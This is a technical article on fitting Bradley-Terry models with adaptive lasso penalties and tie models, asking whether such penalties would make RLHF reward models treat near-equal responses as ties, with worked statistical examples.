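# Penalised Bradley-Terry fitting for pooled preference data, and whether it makes reward models treat near-equal responses as ties

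## Pairwise judgements, the Bradley-Terry model and reward models

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model that turns the results of pairwise comparisons into a score for each item. The gap between two items' scores gives the odds of one beating the other. The items can be chess players, football teams, wines or academic journals. Ernst Zermelo described the model in 1928 for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Machine learning developers now use it to train reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers according to what people prefer.

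An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit almost never gives two items the same score. In the 2010–2011 season of the NFL, the American football league, the Baltimore Ravens and the Pittsburgh Steelers each won 12 games and lost 4, and their fitted scores were 1.75 and 1.74, a difference too small to be meaningful. *The ranking lasso and its application to sport tournaments* (Masarotto and Varin, 2012), which reports this fit, proposes adding a penalty that pulls such close scores to exactly the same value. Statisticians later used the method to merge 31 incomplete journal rankings into one. Reward models seem to have the same problem, since they give different scores to answers that raters find equally good. Whether the same penalty would fix it depends on how much the two settings share, which is less than their common formula suggests.

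### Strengths and odds

Every item $i$ has a latent strength $\mu_i$, a number that nobody observes directly. The model sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(\mu_i - \mu_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equivalently, the log-odds of $i$ beating $j$ equal the difference of their strengths. Equal strengths give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the stronger item a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Some authors use positive strengths $\pi_i = e^{\mu_i}$ instead, which turns the formula into $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, but the model is the same. In this basic form every comparison has a winner and a loser, and ties need an extra device.

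To fit the strengths, write $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$, treat the comparisons as independent, and look for the strengths that maximise the log-likelihood

$$\ell(\mu) = \sum_{i<j} \big[\, w_{ij}\log\sigma(\mu_i-\mu_j) + w_{ji}\log\sigma(\mu_j-\mu_i)\,\big].$$

(For football, Masarotto and Varin also include a term for home advantage.)

Strengths enter this expression only through their differences. Adding 5 to every $\mu_i$ changes no probability, so data cannot determine the overall level. Analysts fix it by convention, usually by making the strengths sum to zero. This is enough only if chains of comparisons connect all the items, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If two leagues never play each other, adding 5 to the strength of every team in one league leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data provide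 no basis for comparing teams across the leagues.

When a chain of comparisons links two items, the model multiplies the odds along it. If $i$ beats $j$ at 4 to 1 and $j$ beats $k$ at 4 to 1, the model gives odds of 16 to 1 that $i$ beats $k$, a 94% chance, even if the two were never compared. The model can therefore rank items from incomplete data, but no set of scores can reproduce the probabilities when preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

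### One pair by hand

Take two items that have met 20 times, with 16 wins for the first, and let $d$ be the difference of their strengths. The log-likelihood is

$$\ell(d) = 16\log\sigma(d) + 4\log\sigma(-d),$$

and its slope is $16 - 20\,\sigma(d)$. The slope vanishes where $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, that is at $d = \log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. The fit reproduces the observed win rate exactly. It is not very precise: the curvature at the maximum is $20 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 3.2$, which gives a standard error of $1/\sqrt{3.2} \approx 0.56$, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 2.5.

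Now suppose the two have met once and the first won. The log-likelihood is $\log\sigma(d)$. Its slope, $1-\sigma(d)$, is positive for every finite $d$, so increasing $d$ always improves the fit, and the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite.

The same happens to any team that wins every match or loses every match. Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates exist if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. A full sports season usually meets this condition, but preference data for language models usually do not when each prompt is taken separately.

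### From a table of strengths to a network

The setting there is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for adjusting a language model to people's preferences. Raters see a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, and pick the better one. Lambert (2025) describes the usual next step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject. Developers take a language model and put a small linear layer on top of its final internal state, so that it returns one number $r_\theta(x,y)$ for a prompt and a response. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network. The number is the reward, and it takes the place of the latent strength. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss for one judgement is

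$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. The loss is the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, and the quantity inside the brackets is the reward margin, the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. This is the standard kind of reward model, though others exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry objective the most common, and Lambert says most preference tuning falls under it.

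Reward modelling keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but changes the estimation problem. A fit to sports results estimates a separate strength for each team. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with fitting a network. Their example of the first kind is Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which people compare whole language models. It had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 matches on average. In reward modelling the "players" are single responses, and there are typically only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses. This is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, since even the theoretical minimum for random pairings grows like $N\log N$. Reward models avoid this problem by computing rewards from the text. Springall (1973) had already used a similar approach,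 making strengths a linear combination of known features, which reduces the model to logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features. A network is the nonlinear version. It can score a response that no rater has seen because it has learned from similar responses. But because the rewards all depend on the same parameters $\theta$, any change to $\theta$ that brings two rewards together will shift others as well.

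It is also somewhat unclear what the probability means for preference data. In football, the same two teams could meet again and get a different result. Sun and colleagues offer one interpretation in which each annotator would always give the same verdict, but annotators have different biases, so the randomness comes from which annotator is asked. $P = 0.8$ then means that four in five annotators prefer the first response. The same formula can also be derived by assuming that the judgement itself is noisy, and a single label is consistent with either interpretation.

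### One prompt, one pair, one judgement

Because the loss contains only differences between rewards for the same prompt, adding any function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent. So if a poem gets a reward of 7.3 and a proof written for a different prompt gets 5.1, that does not mean the poem is better. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the loss carries information only about which response should score higher for the same prompt. A trained network outputs all its rewards on one scale, but ordinary preference data never test that scale across prompts. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting data that compare responses to different prompts, which would test it, though this is not common practice.

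These leagues are also very small. The standard record is a triple of prompt, preferred response and rejected response, and many datasets have one such pair per prompt, judged once. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used a dataset with four annotations per pair but kept only one per pair to imitate ordinary collection. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent annotators for every response, which ruled out many open datasets. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), however, uses four datasets with several annotations per comparison (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM), which range from about 8,000 to about 40,000 examples after filtering.

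In the usual dataset, each prompt taken alone is therefore like the second case worked by hand above, where two items are compared once and the estimate is infinite. A single label gives the direction of a preference but not its size. Any finite margin a reward model assigns to the pair comes from the shared weights, from where training stopped, and from any penalty in the loss.

### What the rewards are for

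The simplest use is best-of-$N$ sampling. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, generated 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters for this. Reinforcement learning also uses their size. It adjusts the language model, written $\pi$ because it acts as a policy, to earn high rewards, and subtracts a charge for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

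$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A margin of $\Delta$ between two responses therefore multiplies their relative odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Malik and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ in their training runs. At that value, even a small false margin can do harm, because a margin of 0.1, which corresponds to a 52.5% preference among raters, would multiply the odds by about 7.4 if training reached the exact solution.

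Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the solution backwards, to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses. What remains is the implicit reward margin

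$$\Delta_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)},$$

and DPO trains the language model directly on $-\log\sigma(\Delta_{\text{DPO}})$. It is again a Bradley-Terry fit, so anything that goes wrong with margins from single labels can go wrong here too.

### Penalties that shrink and penalties that reach zero

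To keep estimates from becoming too extreme when data are scarce, statisticians can subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the parameters from the log-likelihood, then maximise the result. This biases the estimates towards zero but makes them vary less from sample to sample, and a well-chosen penalty improves predictions. A tuning constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Analysts commonly choose it by cross-validation, testing each candidate value on data left out of the fit.

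The ridge penalty is the sum of squared parameters. The lasso penalty, which Tibshirani (1996) introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, is the sum of their absolute values. Tibshirani showed that, in the simplest regression setting, ridge multiplies every coefficient by the same factor below one, while the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero, so lasso estimates can be exactly zero.

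The pair with 16 wins in 20 shows why. At $d = 0$ the log-likelihood has slope $16 - 10 = 6$. The ridge penalty $\lambda d^2$ has slope $2\lambda d$, which is zero at $d = 0$, so the ridge estimate is never exactly zero. The lasso penalty $\lambda|d|$ has slope $\lambda$ for any positive $d$, however small. The lasso estimate therefore satisfies $\sigma(d) = (16-\lambda)/20$ when $\lambda$ is below 6, and is zero when $\lambda$ is 6 or more.

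| $\lambda$ | Ridge estimate of $d$ | Lasso estimate of $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0 |

Either penalty also makes the infinite estimate finite. Hastie (2020) notes in *Ridge Regularization* that a small ridge penalty is enough to do this in logistic regression, and Masarotto and Varin use one for unbeaten teams, with a constant of only $10^{-4}$. The estimate can still be unreasonably large. For one win in one comparison, a ridge penalty of that size gives $d \approx 6.6$, or odds of roughly 750 to 1.

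The lasso treats the single win differently. The gradient of the log-likelihood at zero is only $1 - \tfrac12 = 0.5$, so a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ sets the difference to exactly zero, while the same penalty moves the 16-in-20 estimate only from 1.39 to 1.24. This is attractive, but the zero after one comparison reflects how little evidence there is, and it would appear even if the two items were far apart.

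With more than two items there is a choice of what to penalise. A lasso on the strengths themselves would pull items to the average, which is of little interest in a ranking. Masarotto and Varin put the absolute-value penalty on the differences,

$$\lambda\sum_{i<j} w^{*}_{ij}\,|\mu_i-\mu_j|,$$

with a weight $w^{*}_{ij}$ for each pair that depends on a first estimate of the gap. When a difference reaches zero the two items share one strength, and they are then said to be fused.

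## What it means for two responses to be tied

A developer who wants near-equal responses to come out as ties may have something looser in mind than fused scores, and so may a rater who presses a button marked "tie". People use the word for at least four different things:

- responses A and B have exactly equal latent strengths, so $d = \mu_A - \mu_B = 0$;
- a rater has compared them and reports no preference;
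- the judgements are too few to reveal whatever difference there is;
- there is a difference, but it is too small to matter for the purpose at hand.

Equal strength is a property of the responses and the people who judge them. A report of no preference is a single event. A rater can report no preference when the strengths differ, or pick one response when they are equal. A difference may go undetected just because the dataset is small, and whether a difference matters depends on how the scores will be used. If half of the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the win rate is 50% even though nobody finds the responses equal.

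Some imaginary judgements show how these come apart.

| Judgements | Equal strengths? | Did raters report a tie? | Difference detected? | Too small to matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 raters say "same" | Possibly | Yes | No | Probably, if they looked closely |
| 10 firmly prefer A, 10 firmly prefer B | Possibly, on average | No | No | Not to these raters |
| One rater picks A once | Unknown | No | No | Unknown |
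| 5,200 of 10,000 raters pick A | Almost certainly not | No | Yes | Yes, for many purposes |

In the last row, if the strengths were equal, the count would have a standard deviation of 50, so 5,200 is four standard deviations above half. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 16,000 tries. Yet the estimated strength difference is only $\log(0.52/0.48) \approx 0.08$. The single vote, by contrast, leaves the share of raters who prefer A almost unconstrained, with an exact 95% interval from 2.5% to 100%.

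The ten-against-ten split is harder to classify. If the Bradley-Terry probability means the share of annotators who prefer A, then $d = 0$ correctly summarises the group but describes none of its members, since each has a preference. A split also differs in practice from a unanimous "same", because either response disappoints half the annotators, whereas swapping the responses affects nobody when all are indifferent.

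If each rater votes only once, we cannot tell a divided population from indifferent raters who guess. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models, in which the population consists of groups with their own strengths and the overall probability is a weighted average. If two groups of equal size have gaps of $+3$ and $-3$, the average is $\tfrac12(0.953) + \tfrac12(0.047) = 0.5$, the same as for a gap of zero. Asking the same people twice would tell the two cases apart. If each person's answers are drawn independently, members of the divided population repeat their first answer about 91% of the time, compared with half the time for guessers.

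### Giving ties a probability of their own

Two classical extensions of the Bradley-Terry model include "no preference" as a possible outcome. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind both.

Rao and Kupper (1967) started from perception. Some judges, they noted, "may not be able to express any real preference" because their senses are not sharp enough. Suppose a rater perceives the true gap $d$ plus some random noise, and reports a preference only when the perceived gap is larger than a threshold $\alpha$. With logistic noise this gives

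$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

When the strengths are equal, the tie probability is $(e^\alpha-1)/(e^\alpha+1)$.

Davidson (1970) started from Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Adding a "tie" button should therefore leave the odds of A against B at $e^d$, as they were without it. Davidson also asked that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, so that ties become rarer as the contest becomes more one-sided. Together these requirements give

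$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu},$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Equal strengths now tie with probability $\nu/(1+\nu)$. (Some authors write $\nu$ where this formula has $2\nu$, which changes the expression to $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so fitted values from different papers may not be comparable.)

Chen and colleagues assume that evenly matched responses tie half the time, which means $e^\alpha = 3$ and $\nu = 1$. At those settings the models agree about equal responses and diverge as the gap grows:

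| Gap $d$ | Tie probability, Rao-Kupper | Tie probability, Davidson | Odds of A over B without ties, Rao-Kupper | Odds of A over B without ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 42% | 47% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 11% | 30% | 53 | 20 |

A single verdict of "same" is therefore weak evidence that two responses are equal. It favours a gap of 0 over a gap of 1 by a factor of 1.2 under Rao-Kupper and 1.06 under Davidson. A clear win does not rule out equality either, since equal responses produce a clear win half the time.

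The choice of model also determines whether an analyst can safely drop ties. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, show that Davidson's model splits into two stages: whether the comparison is decisive, and who wins if it is. The second stage is exactly Bradley-Terry with gap $d$, so under this model dropping ties wastes data but does not distort the gap. The Rao-Kupper model does not split this way. If it is the true model, a gap of 1 produces odds of 4.4 among the decisive votes, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to those votes would estimate the gap as 1.47.

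Arnaudo and colleagues also note that Rao-Kupper is a case of the ordered logit, a standard model for graded outcomes. Masarotto and Varin use this form, called a cumulative-link model, to extend their ranking method to sports with draws. Code a loss for A as 0, a tie as 1 and a win as 2, and set

$$P(Y \le y) = \sigma(\delta_y - d), \qquad \delta_0 = -\delta_1.$$

The cutpoints $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ separate wins, ties and losses. They are symmetric, so swapping A and B only swaps wins and losses. The cutpoint $\delta_1$ is the same as the threshold $\alpha$. More cutpoints would allow answers such as "slightly better" and "much better".

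Masarotto and Varin fitted this model to a season of American college hockey, in which 125 of 1,083 matches (11.5%) were tied, and estimated $\delta_1 = 0.288$. With that threshold, two equal teams on neutral ice would tie about 14% of their matches, and the other 86% would have a winner.

### Half a win each

A simpler method keeps the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood and counts each tie as half a win for each side. A tie then contributes $\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) + \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)$ to the log-likelihood. This term is largest at $d = 0$, so every tie pulls the two strengths together. The method needs no extra parameter, and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard uses it.

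If 20 comparisons give 12 wins for A, 4 for B and 4 ties, half-win coding credits A with 14 wins and estimates the gap as $\log(14/6) \approx 0.85$. Dropping the ties gives $\log(12/4) \approx 1.10$. Davidson's model, with $\nu$ fitted to this one pair, also gives 1.10, while Rao-Kupper gives 0.90. Because the same 20 judgements can produce different estimates, interpreting a reward margin requires knowing how the model's developers treated ties.

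Half-win coding also removes the distinction between raters who are indifferent and raters who are divided. Twenty verdicts of "same" are coded as ten wins each, so the fit returns $d = 0$ with a standard error of 0.45, exactly as it does for a ten-against-ten split. After 20 unanimous verdicts of "same", however, one can be 95% confident that at least 86% of such raters would say "same", because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. A's win probability, which Fang and colleagues define with ties split equally between the sides, must then lie within about 7 percentage points of even. The ten-against-ten split leaves it anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A tie likelihood does record this difference, but in $\nu$ or $\alpha$ rather than in the gap. If an analyst fits one such constant for the whole dataset, the difference for any particular pair is mostly lost again.

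### Why a failed test does not show equality

An analyst might instead test whether the win rate differs from 50%, and call the responses tied if the test finds nothing. This confuses a shortage of data with a shortage of difference. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of decisive votes needed to detect a true win rate of $\tfrac12 + \delta$ as roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2},$$

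for a test at the usual 5% level that succeeds 90% of the time. One of Lee's examples is a pair of models with a win rate of 56% after 50 votes. Detecting a preference of that size reliably would take about 731. With only 50 votes, the test would miss it more than four times in five.

Small margins like this are fairly common. Among pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found that 17.6% had an estimated win rate within 10 points of 50%, and on BigCodeArena, a similar platform for code, the figure was 41%. But an estimate near 50% does not by itself show that two models are nearly equal. With 200 votes, the standard error is 3.5 points, so an observed win rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate above 60%.

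To show that two responses are nearly equal, an analyst has to presume that they differ and test whether the data rule this out. An equivalence test does this with a margin $m$, set in advance as the smallest departure from $\tfrac12$ that matters. It tests two hypotheses, that A's true win rate is at least $\tfrac12 + m$ and that it is at most $\tfrac12 - m$. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the analyst may conclude that the rate lies between these bounds. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between them. With too few votes, the interval is too wide for the test to conclude that the responses are tied.

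Proving equivalence costs about as much as detecting a difference. If the true rate is exactly 50%, a 90% chance of success requires

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.645)^2}{4m^2} \approx \frac{2.7}{m^2}$$

votes, or about 1,080 for a margin of 5 points and 6,800 for a margin of 2. The 5,200 votes out of 10,000 give a 90% interval from 51.2% to 52.8%. They establish equivalence within 5 points but not within 2, and they also establish that the strengths are not equal. There is no contradiction in this.

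The margin within which two responses count as tied has to be chosen for the use, because statistics cannot supply it. A 52% preference hardly matters to someone choosing one of two responses to show a reader. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where a small $\beta$ can greatly amplify even a correct difference in reward. Raters would lose little in quality, but the policy could almost stop producing a response nearly as good as the other.

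An ordinary preference dataset has one judgement per pair, so nobody can run such a test on a single pair. Evidence of near-equality has to come from many similar pairs taken together or from raters who report it directly.

### How often raters report a tie

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Voters called a tie in 35% of comparisons between unrelated models, 44% of those between versions of one model, and 43% of those between different sizes of a model from the same generation. Related models tend to have closer scores, which explains some of the difference, but they usually tied more often even than unrelated models with similarly close scores.

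More surprisingly, when votes between related models were not ties, they were also more lopsided. With ties dropped, votes between versions of one model were as one-sided as Bradley-Terry would predict for a gap 37% larger. That figure fell to 21% with Davidson's model and 19% with half-win coding. For different sizes of one model, the three figures were 26%, 23% and 10%. The treatment of ties therefore changes the size of the effect a good deal but does not remove it.

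If a single gap governs every outcome, a smaller gap should bring both more ties and a more even split of the remaining votes. Bakshi and colleagues found more ties but a less even split, which is hard to reconcile with such a model. They explain this by saying that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters who notice those details tend to agree about them. Two samples from the same language model are even closer copies, and reward models train on many such pairs. Bakshi and colleagues point out that their scores belong to whole models, so it is still only a hypothesis that the pattern holds for single responses.

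Other datasets do not let raters report a tie. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected judgements on 40,476 pairs using a scale from $-3$ (the first response is much better) to $3$ (the second is much better), with no zero. Under their guidelines, raters who consider two responses tied should "slightly prefer the shorter one". The released data nevertheless contain labels of 0, which NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset card describes as "about the same".

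These zeros come from how the scores are processed. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree best, discard the pair if these differ by more than 2, then average and round. Under those rules, three scores produce a 0 only when two raters slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. If all three considered the responses tied and followed the guidelines, they would each slightly prefer the shorter one, and the label would be a preference of size 1 for that response.

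Wang and colleagues leave out pairs scored zero when they train reward models. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which loads the training data, enters the same response as both chosen and rejected for these pairs, with a warning that "we don't know which response is better". The reward margin is then zero whatever the weights are, so the pair contributes no gradient.

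The frequency of near-equal labels also seems to depend on who runs the annotation. In the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference the labels cluster around 0, while in the general, science and code parts they peak near $-2$ and $2$. Different companies managed the two groups of raters, and Wang and colleagues suspect that one company trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgements. Their other explanation is that the multilingual prompts are easier.

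When the judge is a language model, ties may come from a coarse scoring scale. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt scored identically. Asking the judge to pick the better of two responses recovered much of the missing information, which means many of those ties were due to rounding between responses the judge could tell apart.

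### Raters who disagree

Splits are also common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several raters per pair: MultiPref, where four raters could choose either response or a tie, and HelpSteer2, where three to five raters scored each response separately. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

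Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair, and concluded that taste or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of them. The most frequent cause was how long and detailed a response should be, which appeared in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Factual and similar errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. These findings suggest that most of the disagreements were not careless errors, which would have been reasonable to average away.

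Common cleaning steps hide such splits from the final labels. Suppose five raters judge a pair under the HelpSteer3-Preference rules, and three strongly prefer A while two strongly prefer B. The rules keep the three scores that agree best, which here are the majority's, so the pair enters the dataset as a unanimous strong preference for A. If the raters split two against two, the rules would remove the pair.

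### Differences that nobody notices

Two responses may differ even when every judge sincerely calls them the same. Arnaudo and colleagues asked a language model to compare pairs of texts, such as cover letters, and name the features on which they differed. They recorded a zero for each feature the model did not mention. They argue that such a zero "signals lack of salience as much as similarity", because the letters may be equally good on that feature or the feature may not have stood out enough to be mentioned. When they fitted a separate constant for each feature, the implied values of $\nu$ ranged over two orders of magnitude, so a zero was much stronger evidence of similarity for some features than for others.

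Their zeros come from a model judging single features, whereas a preference rater gives one overall verdict, but the same thing could easily happen with people. Suppose 20 raters read two long proofs, one of which has a sign error halfway through, and all say "same". A rater who checked every line would have a firm preference, but 20 more raters who read the same way as the first 20 would probably miss the error too, and their votes would only narrow the confidence interval around a gap of zero.

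## How the adaptive lasso makes scores equal

The adaptive ranking lasso can give two items exactly the same score even if no judge ever called them a tie. Masarotto and Varin estimate the strengths by solving

$$\hat\mu = \arg\min_{\mu}\Big\{-\ell(\mu) + \lambda\sum_{i<j} w^{*}_{ij}\,|\mu_i-\mu_j|\Big\}, \qquad w^{*}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|\tilde\mu_i-\tilde\mu_j|},$$

where $\ell$ is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood and $\tilde\mu$ is the pilot estimate, a first fit with almost no penalty. The weights come from the pilot estimate and then stay fixed. Two teams whose pilot scores differ by 0.1 get a weight of 10, and two whose scores differ by 2 get a weight of 0.5, so the penalty presses hardest on gaps that already look small.

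With fixed weights the problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. At $\lambda = 0$ the solution is the ordinary maximum likelihood fit. As $\lambda$ grows, items merge into fewer, larger groups until they all share one score.

The sum runs over all pairs because the items have no known order before the fit. An older method, the fused lasso, penalises only differences between neighbours in a given order, such as successive decades. Gertheiss and Tutz (2010), in *Sparse Modeling of Categorial Explanatory Variables*, used the all-pairs penalty to group Munich's 25 districts by rent level, and got 10 groups. They also tried penalising only differences between adjacent districts. The estimates for two similar districts in different parts of the city were then 0.007 apart instead of equal, because no chain of fused districts connected them.

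### The rule for one pair

Take two items that have met $n$ times, with $k$ wins for the first, and suppose that $k$ is more than half of $n$. The pilot gap is $\tilde d = \log\frac{k}{n-k}$. At $d = 0$ the log-likelihood rises with slope $k - n/2$, while the penalty $\lambda |d|/\tilde d$ rises with slope $\lambda/\tilde d$. If the penalty is at least as steep, the best estimate is zero. The penalty therefore fuses the pair when

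$$\big|k - \tfrac{n}{2}\big|\cdot|\tilde d| \;\le\; \lambda,$$

where the absolute values cover the case in which the second item won more often. Otherwise the estimate satisfies

$$\sigma(\hat d) = \frac{k - \lambda/\tilde d}{n},$$

as if the winner had won $\lambda/\tilde d$ fewer of the $n$ comparisons. The plain lasso, which gives every pair a weight of 1, takes away $\lambda$ wins whatever the record.

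| Wins in 20 | Pilot gap | Smallest $\lambda$ that fuses the pair | Adaptive estimate at $\lambda = 1$ | Plain lasso estimate at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 13 | 0.62 | 1.86 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 14 | 0.85 | 3.39 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 8.32 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 17.6 | 1.97 | 1.73 |

The third column is for the adaptive penalty. The same rule covers half-win coding, since a tie adds half a win to $k$.

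The two penalties look similar at $\lambda = 1$, but the difference matters when an analyst wants to fuse equal pairs reliably without distorting the others. If every pair has 10,000 judgements, the number of wins between two items of equal strength varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the plain lasso needs $\lambda = 98$ to fuse such a pair 95% of the time. It then also removes 98 wins from every other pair, which lowers a 70% win rate by about one percentage point, or twice its standard error. The adaptive penalty fuses equal pairs just as often with $\lambda = 3.84$, which removes only 4.5 wins from the 70% pair, or 0.05 of a percentage point.

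Zou (2006) proved in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* that the values of $\lambda$ that give the plain lasso its best rate of estimation do not reliably pick out the zero coefficients, and that in some problems no value of $\lambda$ does. Zou simulated regressions with four predictors, three of which mattered, and chose correlations that would make the plain lasso fail. As the samples grew from 60 to 300 and the noise fell, the share of datasets in which some $\lambda$ recovered the right three predictors stayed at about half for the plain lasso. When the penalty weights were one over the pilot estimates, the share rose from 67% to 100%.

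The weights do not always help. In Zou's noisiest simulation with a few large effects and only 20 observations, the plain lasso predicted better, with a median relative error of 0.275 against 0.336 for the adaptive lasso, probably because a noisy pilot estimate gives noisy weights. The weights did help in Masarotto and Varin's analysis of the NFL season. The plain penalty often put teams in different groups from their closest neighbours, and the groups crossed one another as $\lambda$ changed, while the adaptive penalty merged neighbours first.

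### Fusing as a significance test

The condition for fusing is close to a familiar test. Write $\hat p = k/n$ for the observed win rate. When $\hat p$ is near one half, $\tilde d \approx 4(\hat p - \tfrac12)$, so

$$\big|k-\tfrac n2\big|\cdot|\tilde d| \;\approx\; 4n\big(\hat p-\tfrac12\big)^2 = z^2,$$

where $z$ is the usual statistic for testing whether the win rate differs from 50%. The penalty fuses the pair when $z^2$ is at most $\lambda$. For 11 wins in 20, both sides equal 0.20 to two decimals. Further from equality the match is rougher: 16 wins in 20 give $z^2 = 7.2$, against 8.3 for the exact product. Pötscher and Schneider (2008), in *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator*, analysed the simplest possible case, the mean of normal observations with known variance. There the rule $z^2 \le \lambda$ is exact.

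Setting $\lambda = 3.84$ thus amounts to running a two-sided test at the 5% level and fusing the pairs whose scores do not differ significantly.

Consider a true preference of 52 to 48, a difference hardly anyone would care about. If the observed record matches the true rate, the product is $0.02n \times 0.080$, which passes 3.84 at about 2,400 judgements. With that many judgements, the penalty separates the pair about half the time. Under the normal approximation, the chance that it fuses the pair is 93% with 100 judgements, 76% with 1,000 and 2% with 10,000.

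A 70:30 preference is much more noticeable. With ten judgements, though, the most likely record is 7 to 3, and the product is $2 \times 0.85 = 1.7$, well below 3.84. Separating the pair takes at least eight wins, so the exact binomial probability of fusing it is 62%. With the same $\lambda$, the penalty will therefore usually make the 70:30 pair a tie after ten judgements and give the 52:48 pair different scores after ten thousand. A developer who wants ties to mean "too close to matter" would want the opposite in both cases.

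Raising $\lambda$ does not solve this. Fusing a pair with 5,200 wins in 10,000 takes $\lambda = 16$, and at that value the penalty also fuses a pair with 16 wins in 20, whose estimated odds are 4 to 1.

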